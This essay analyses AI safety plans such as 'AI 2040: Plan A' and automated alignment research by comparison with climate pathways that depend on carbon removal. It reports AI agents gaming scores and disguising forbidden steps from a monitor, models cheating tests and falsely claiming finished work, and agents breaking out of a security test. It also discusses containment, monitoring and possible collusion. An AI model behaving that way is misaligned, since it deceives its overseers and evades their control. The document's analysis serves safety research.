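Two techniques have to work before the company can trust the systems. The first is to study models that resemble schemers, such as models trained to behave like them, in the hope that the lessons apply to real schemers. The second is to build behavioural tests that show whether a handoff would go well, and improve the systems until they pass. The second technique depends on the first because the tests are only informative if the systems aren't scheming.

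Greenblatt and Larsen consider what to do if these methods fail. If the company notices the failure, it can switch to approaches that it has good theoretical reasons to trust, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable so that it can't scheme unnoticed. If the methods work but too slowly, the company may run out of time. If they fail and nobody notices, the company won't know that it needs to change its plan.

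They also describe ways to avoid the handoff. The company could stop, let its competitors overtake it, and give them whatever safety methods it finds. They doubt that chief executives would agree to this. Another idea, also unproven, is to copy human brains into computers so that human minds could work at the speed of AI. They guess, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of enormous effort, and call it almost hopeless in Plan C.

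They also expect AI to speed up safety research less than AI research in general, because safety work is harder to check. In one of their estimates, the safety speed-up is the general speed-up raised to the power of 0.6, so when AI makes general research 15 times faster, safety research becomes about 5 times faster (15^0.6 ≈ 5.1). At that rate, a nine-month pause would give the company just under four years' worth of safety research. If it kept building more capable systems instead, safety research would fall further behind every month.

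Greenblatt and Larsen consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the plan's most likely outcome, and recommend it only as a good use of very limited time. They expect real companies to do worse, by drifting into a handoff without deciding on one.

### What automated researchers have achieved

The best evidence that AI systems can do some alignment research came out in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, inventing facts, and giving harmful answers when a user tricks the model.

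For each kind of failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. It could then read the other agents' results and try again. On each test the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

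(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests (the nth root of the product of n shares). A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, though its ordinary average would be 33%. This made it harder to succeed by doing better on one test at the expense of the others. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also kept one more test completely hidden from the agents.

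On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and mostly held when another AI system probed the models in longer conversations. But the gains were only partial. In two runs on models' tendency to agree with users, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents found a better method than the best human idea for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

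This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents had about 150 scored attempts at each failure. The best of 150 noisy results will also look better than it is. The comparison still shows that agents can cheaply supply many methods worth a closer look.

In another experiment, a system trained a slightly more capable one, as the plans require. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it had raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was improving the model against the same audit that produced the final score. The two models were also almost equally capable, so the result doesn't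 show that a system could align one far more capable than itself.

Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of agents cheating among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them the agent submitted the same method again in the hope of a lucky score, in 10 it built training data that imitated the tests, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden step from the reviewing system. A few cases involved more than one of these. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the 2.4% includes only the cases the monitor found. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, but a scheming agent would be.

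### Research that nobody can score

Chen and colleagues chose failures that have tests, and warn that their results may not extend to research without clear measures of success. New or rare kinds of failure have no test for agents to improve against. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the most important part of alignment research lacks clear measures of success.

Before releasing a new generation of models, a developer needs an overall estimate of the chance that they are scheming. Nobody can measure this directly without releasing a system that may be dangerous. Researchers have to infer it from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and experts can disagree about what that evidence shows. Bowkis and colleagues call such work hard to supervise, because human judgement about it is often wrong in systematic ways.

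Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a new system is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety rise to about 1,000 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers share an assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the papers provide no evidence when the assumption is wrong, the chance of scheming is about 5%, or fifty times higher, even if each paper is otherwise sound.

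Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse when AI systems do the work. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also produce more papers than people can check carefully, and might eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

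None of this requires the agents to be scheming. Bowkis and colleagues point to ordinary models that already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and when OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, it claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time.

Errors like these are still fairly easy to catch, and the argument that later ones will be harder to catch is mostly theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could test it, such as having one group hide errors in a set of papers for another to find. The two papers agree that agents can make progress where a test defines success, but the plans also need agents or people to make judgements that no test can settle.

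### Can developers test and correct as they go?

Some critics reject the whole approach without going into these details. They argue that a company that expects AI to solve alignment has admitted that the problem is too hard for its own researchers. The company doesn't know how hard the problem is, it relies on a method that nobody has ever used, and failure could be catastrophic, so they say it shouldn't build the system. They also want companies to describe such plans as dangerous and to support a worldwide halt, because a confident plan makes a halt seem unnecessary.

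The critics can't show that the method will fail, and every method starts out unproven. Researchers can also test this one on weak models at little risk, as Chen and colleagues did. The objection is much stronger for the later steps, when the systems are capable enough that a failed trial could do permanent damage. Supporters can also argue that if a careful company stops, a less careful one will build the system with worse methods. That is a reason to prefer the careful company, but it doesn't make its method more likely to work.

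Developers mainly reply that they can find and fix problems along the way. When Leike resigned from OpenAI, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". They put more weight on testing current models than on theories about future ones. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argues that a deep scientific understanding of alignment could easily take many years, and that developers can't count on having that long. It predicts that people will "muddle through" with a good chance of success, assuming they can detect serious misalignment in early systems about as capable as humans.

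Recent events partly support this reply. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do.

Rodriguez raised a similar argument with Kokotajlo. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. She said OpenAI would learn from this and asked why developers couldn't keep learning in the same way. Kokotajlo answered that some failures stay hidden until it is too late. A capable, misaligned system might realise that its aims differ from its developers' and conceal this until it no longer needs to. He also expected several major changes in how developers build AI before superintelligence, each of which could force them to stop and redo earlier work.

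Both sides can be right about different failures. Testing and correcting works for failures that show up in tests, as it did with the shelved model. That case is no evidence about hidden failures, because a test that missed one would look like a success. Bowkis and colleagues compare this with physics, where most scientists once believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Experiments eventually corrected them and the delay did little harm, but with a dangerous AI system the correction might come only after its release.

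Developers can catch some hidden failures by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Plan A relies partly on this. But OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor. If that continues with later models, developers will have to rely more on behaviour, which a scheming system would control most carefully.

### Who would stop?

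In most of these plans, the safest response to failure is to pause. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

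Anthropic argues, as supporters of automated alignment do, that if only the most careful company stops, the others carry on and the world may be no safer. But the change removes the pause when a company has the least time to check its work. Under Plan C, the leading company has to spend a lead of perhaps a few months on safety, and a company can easily decide that such a lead is not significant enough.

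OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company may hold a model back when it judges the risk too high. But that depends on the company's own judgement at the time, under pressure from investors and competitors to release the model. In Plan A, a company would not have to make this choice alone, because both governments would impose the same limits on their own companies, and each could use inspections to check that the other was keeping to them.

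## How far does the climate comparison hold for AI?

Climate pathways and most plans for safe superintelligence both start from a goal and rely on a technique that nobody has shown to work at the required scale. This similarity suggests what to ask of an AI plan, but it can't show whether the plan will fail. AI planners are in a better position than climate modellers in some respects and a much worse one in others.

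### What the two cases share

People often liken AI safety to climate change, mostly because of the politics. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, notes that both debates involve a point of no return and prophets of doom, and suspects that both fields lack political will more than technical solutions. The essay doesn't compare modelled climate pathways with AI plans. This table's closer comparison between them is an inference from the two records, not an established finding.

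| | Climate pathways | AI plans |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 1.5 °C in 2100 | Superintelligence that people can trust |
| Late technique | Large-scale carbon removal | Automated alignment research |
| Action now that it may replace | Faster emission cuts | Slower development, or a halt |
| Change after a missed milestone | A higher peak and more removal | Later dates, broader goals, weaker promises to pause |

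A plan's goal determines how much it needs a technique that arrives late. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040: Plan A* comes from researchers who think people can't prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready. Climate modellers long treated growing energy demand in much the same way, but pathway P1 avoided BECCS by assuming that people would use less energy. Likewise, people wouldn't have to align superintelligence if they never built it.

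The least certain part of the comparison is whether the promise of automated alignment makes companies less cautious now. Grant and colleagues could run a climate model with and without carbon removal, but nobody can observe the same AI company with and without the prospect of automated alignment. Companies also have strong reasons to keep building that are unrelated to alignment, such as pressure from competitors and investors, just as governments had reasons to delay before anyone proposed BECCS.

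When emissions didn't fall, the IEA kept its target of 1.5 °C in 2100 but published a pathway in which warming peaks higher before then. AI companies have changed their promises instead. OpenAI disbanded its alignment team and later set a broader goal, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A peak of 1.7 °C is clearly worse than one of 1.5 °C, but there is no common measure of how far an AI plan has moved.

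### What can an analogy show?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of that analogy say the two technologies are too different. Hatz found three uses for it that don't depend on a close likeness:

- The older case supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing the newer one.
- It warns people about approaches that are unlikely to work.
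- It makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

One warning in the review applies directly to plans that leave safety until late. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. He argued that ideas would leak from an AI project at a similar rate, so a team that put off safety work until just before it built powerful AI would have rivals close behind and little time to do it.

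The climate record can supply concepts and warnings for AI, but it can't show how likely an AI plan is to succeed. Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) has grown slowly because of land, pipelines and a lack of buyers, and none of these limits applies to software. Its record is therefore almost no evidence about whether automated alignment research will work. It does show that a plan can depend on an untested assumption for years without most of its readers noticing.

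### Which way do the differences cut?

A solver computes climate pathways. Anyone with the data can add up the tonnes of carbon removal, compare the total with current removal and look up the growth limit that the modeller entered. If the limits contradict each other, the solver finds no solution. AI plans are written in prose, and no program checks them for contradictions.

Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A, wrote that it's not very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. The Plan A team replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that it is very difficult, because ideas that seemed good kept clashing with other parts of the story. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example. The team wanted the United States and China to agree on an early pause, noticed that much of the equipment needed to verify it didn't exist, and added a crash programme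 to develop it. Writing a plan out clearly catches some errors, but only those that the writers or their reviewers notice. This makes AI plans harder to trust than climate pathways.

Failure could also be worse with AI than with climate. If a climate plan fails, people live in a warmer world where they can still cut emissions, and temperatures may eventually come down. People who lost control of a superintelligent system might never get a second chance. As with carbon removal, the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be to justify acting early, so even a small chance that automated alignment fails can justify a lot of caution. But waiting also has risks. Astral Codex Ten lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing politics among the dangers that grow while people delay AI that could help to prevent them.

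AI researchers can test their techniques much faster than climate engineers can. A carbon capture plant takes years to build, while Chen and colleagues' agents tried out alignment methods in two days. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. If so, they could learn in months what took climate planners two decades. But quick trials are safe only on models too weak to do lasting harm, and these may behave quite differently from a model that can deceive its testers, whereas a small BECCS plant works much like a large one.

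A sceptic who treated every unproven technique as another BECCS would have been badly wrong about solar power. Automated research has some of the same advantages as solar, since companies can run thousands of copies of an agent and would pay for them anyway to speed up their other research. Judging whether a new AI system is scheming is more like carbon capture, because customers don't pay for it directly and a company doesn't quickly find out when it has done it badly. Sceptics could therefore be wrong about how much research AI agents will do and still be right about judging scheming, which is the part that matters most for safety.

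The last difference is that AI progress itself produces the technique the plan relies on later. A more capable model is more dangerous but also better at alignment research, whereas another coal plant does nothing to improve BECCS. This gives AI developers an argument for continuing that coal companies never had, but it is a good argument only if the research improves faster than the problem gets harder. Greenblatt and Larsen expect AI to speed up safety work less than AI research in general.

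### Five tests and a plan to try them on

The climate record suggests five tests for a plan that counts on an unproven technique:

1. Run the plan again without the technique.
2. State how well the technique works now and how well it has to work.
3. Keep missed milestones visible.
4. Say in advance what would make people stop.
5. Check whether the plan's techniques could all fail for the same reason.

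*AI 2040: Plan A* is a good plan to test because it's so detailed. It delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide from a Japanese consultancy, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and stop all new training, research restarts in 2030, and the pause for alignment work begins in 2035.

AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid. A blueprint isn't enough to win the contract, but a client can fairly refuse to consider a bid without one. Likewise, the group doesn't claim that writing a scenario proves the plan in it would work. It also admits that a detailed scenario can make its writers overconfident and tie them to one version of the future.

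In their reply to Krier, they quote Eisenhower's remark that "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything", and say that events will certainly depart from Plan A. They argue that Plan A leaves far more room for trial and error than the alternatives, because it gives people ten extra years to experiment, while other plans give them a few months at most. They also wish they had separated their predictions more clearly from their recommendations.

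This is a good answer to Krier's complaint that the plan is too rigid, but a weaker one to the doubt raised by the climate record. The solver ensured that the 1.5 °C pathways were consistent too, yet many of them still had carbon capture growing faster than any comparable industry had grown.

### What if a technique fails?

Plan A depends on two unproven things, automated alignment research and the deal that buys time for it. The authors have estimated what happens without the deal. Eli Lifland, one of them, compared the plans on the assumption that governments or companies attempt each from early 2029. These are some of his median estimates as Hamamoto reports them, along with the range of odds that five of the authors give for each plan actually happening:

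| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's programme by force | About 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C: the leading company spends its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

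Lifland says he is very unsure of the exact figures but confident that Plan A is much better than the others. Comparing the plans shows how much the outcome depends on the deal, just as model runs without BECCS showed how much climate pathways depended on carbon removal. It also shows that the most likely plan is the one he considers most dangerous. His figures imply a 28% risk of takeover under Plan A. In 2025, Greenblatt, a co-author, put the risk at 7% for his own version of the plan. Their definitions differ, but a fourfold gap between colleagues is a reason not to rely on either number.

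The nearest thing to a run without automated research is Plan S, which halts progress at the frontier for at least a few years. Lifland's table has no estimates for it. In Plan A itself, people could extend the pause if alignment remained unsolved, for as long as the deal lasted. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the authors' own analysis gives a chance of about 48% that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it comes to about 6% a year:

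- The chance that the deal is still in good order after 10 years is 52%.
- After 20 years it is 0.52 × 0.52, or about 27%.

If alignment took twenty years instead of ten, the chance of still having a working deal when the research was finished would roughly halve.

Friedman's main objection is that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply stipulate the political change that the policy needs. AI Futures Project has a similar rule that nobody in a scenario should ignore their incentives for no apparent reason. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's writers assume a wise American government but have other countries behave realistically. That assumption is fair in a recommendation to the American government, which can hardly show what its advice would achieve without assuming that somebody takes it. The IEA similarly assumed that all countries would cooperate.

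Plan A has to explain why China would agree. The Soviet Union turned down the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, and one study in Hatz's review concludes that it saw the proposal as an attempt to secure American dominance. Plan A argues that China would accept a deal that forces a tie because China is behind.

### Can outsiders follow the plan's progress?

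The gap for novel carbon removal is easy to measure, since removal has to grow from 0.002 billion tonnes a year today to a median of 3.5 billion in 2050. Parts of Plan A can be checked in a similar way. According to Astral Codex Ten, the devices for verifying what happens in a data centre would take one or two years to get ready. Containment has to hold systems as capable as the best human experts for years, but OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a security test in the Hugging Face break-in. Plan A's data centres would be much harder to escape, because their connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

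Alignment itself has no such measure. In the plan, people hand over the most dangerous powers once they are "very certain" that the systems are aligned, and that certainty has no unit. The plan could still specify what evidence would be enough, for example that independent auditors find every flaw deliberately hidden in a series of test models.

UNEP kept its missed milestone visible by drawing the old and new pathways in the same chart. The AI Futures Project keeps a public list of changes to its scenario, and Hamamoto found entries as late as 23 September 2026. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI research fully automated in 2027, and Plan A puts this in 2030. These dates come from different authors, each of whom chose the year by which he gave roughly even odds of things going that fast, so the three-year gap can be mistaken for a slipped forecast. Kokotajlo, whose estimate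 set the earlier date, still expects events to move somewhat faster than Plan A describes.

The team calls the plan's dates provisional and would recommend going slower or faster depending on the evidence. That's sensible, but it makes it hard to say that the plan has fallen behind. The steps that have to come first are easier to check. If governments are to use verification devices in 2029 and the devices take up to two years to develop, someone has to be paying for the work by 2027.

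### What would make people stop?

The Paris Agreement has a ceiling, "well below 2 °C", but modellers have let the peak in their pathways rise towards it, and no government has to do anything in particular when emissions miss the path. Plan A is better in this respect because its 2035 pause depends on AI systems' capability, which people can test, and governments would agree on the level beforehand.

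The plan also has a mechanism in case the deal breaks down. Hamamoto describes China building its new data centres in Canada and the United States building its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other side's forces. A country that broke the deal would lose its chips. Krier found this idea hard to take seriously. The logic comes from nuclear deterrence, where it has never been tested by an actual breakdown.

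From 2040, people in the scenario hand so many institutions and so much equipment to AI systems that they couldn't shut them all down. Any decision to stop has to come before then. The judgement that alignment has succeeded is therefore the most important one in the plan, but it has the least definite standard. A trigger written years ahead, with a named body to apply it, would be much harder to argue away than a general promise to be very certain.

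### Could the techniques fail together?

BECCS and direct air capture both put their CO2 underground, so a shortage of storage sites would hold back both, and including both in a pathway doesn't protect against that shortage. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses of this kind in AI safety. Many developers favour "defence in depth", which means using several safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if they are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

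Most real cases lie between these extremes, like the earlier example of ten papers that share an assumption. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, and half of that chance comes from one cause that defeats all ten at once, the chance that they all fail is about 5%. The nine extra safeguards only halve the risk of relying on one.

Dung and Mai judged whether each of seven conditions could defeat each of seven techniques. The table gives their judgements for five of the techniques. Developers already use two of these, training models on feedback from people and on feedback from other AI systems. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor teaches a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

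| Could this defeat the technique? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Capabilities jump suddenly or go far beyond human level | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
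| Narrow training makes a model behave badly in general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In an analysis they call exploratory, Dung and Mai find that the three cheapest techniques fail under almost the same conditions, so a company that combines them gains much less protection than using three techniques suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other far better, although nobody has shown that debate works in practice. The analysis consists of reasoned yes-or-no judgements, so it doesn't show how likely each condition is, or how often two techniques exposed to the same condition would fail together.

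Automated alignment research would share several of these weaknesses. Developers would probably train the research agents with the same methods, and someone would have to judge the agents' work, which is a problem if judging research is no easier than doing it.

Plan A's safeguards against escape are more varied. Guards search people for storage devices, slow connections limit what can leave, and AI systems from different companies and countries monitor each other. If the AI systems colluded, they could defeat the monitoring, but the connections would still be slow. The plan also makes training methods public so that dozens of companies can catch up. This helps outsiders find flaws, but it could also lead companies to build systems that share those flaws. Containment can't protect people from research that is subtly wrong, because the research is meant to leave the data centre.

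All of these measures in Plan A also depend on the deal, just as BECCS and direct air capture both depend on underground storage. If the deal collapsed, the inspections, the limits on capability and the time for research would all be lost at once.

### Plans that survive a failure

Some people in AI safety want plans that would still work if any one of their conditions turned out to be false. Most plans are a series of steps, each of which depends on the last. If a plan has eight conditions and each has a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9^8, or about 43%. If three such plans were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 82%.

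If all three plans need the same international deal, and the deal has a 50% chance of lasting, the chance that at least one plan works can't exceed 50%, however good the rest of each plan is. Someone who wants to improve the odds should therefore look first for requirements that all the plans share.

Multiplying the odds of each step can make any plan look hopeless, because a critic can always divide the plan into more steps, and each extra step lowers the product unless the critic raises the odds of the others to match. People also adapt when a step fails, as Plan A expects them to. The figures are more useful for comparing plans than for judging one by itself.

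Broader plans also cost more. In Dung and Mai's analysis, two of the techniques with the fewest weaknesses are among the most expensive. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but not pursue goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and think private companies are unlikely to accept that while competitors race ahead. They suggest that governments fund the work.

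They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve, such as ways of training AI systems that don't resist being switched off, in case current systems start to resist. As with BECCS, nobody can build such a reserve quickly once an emergency has begun. A company that wanted to switch to a different kind of AI within a few months would need one that already worked, and someone would have to pay for it years before anyone knew whether it was necessary.
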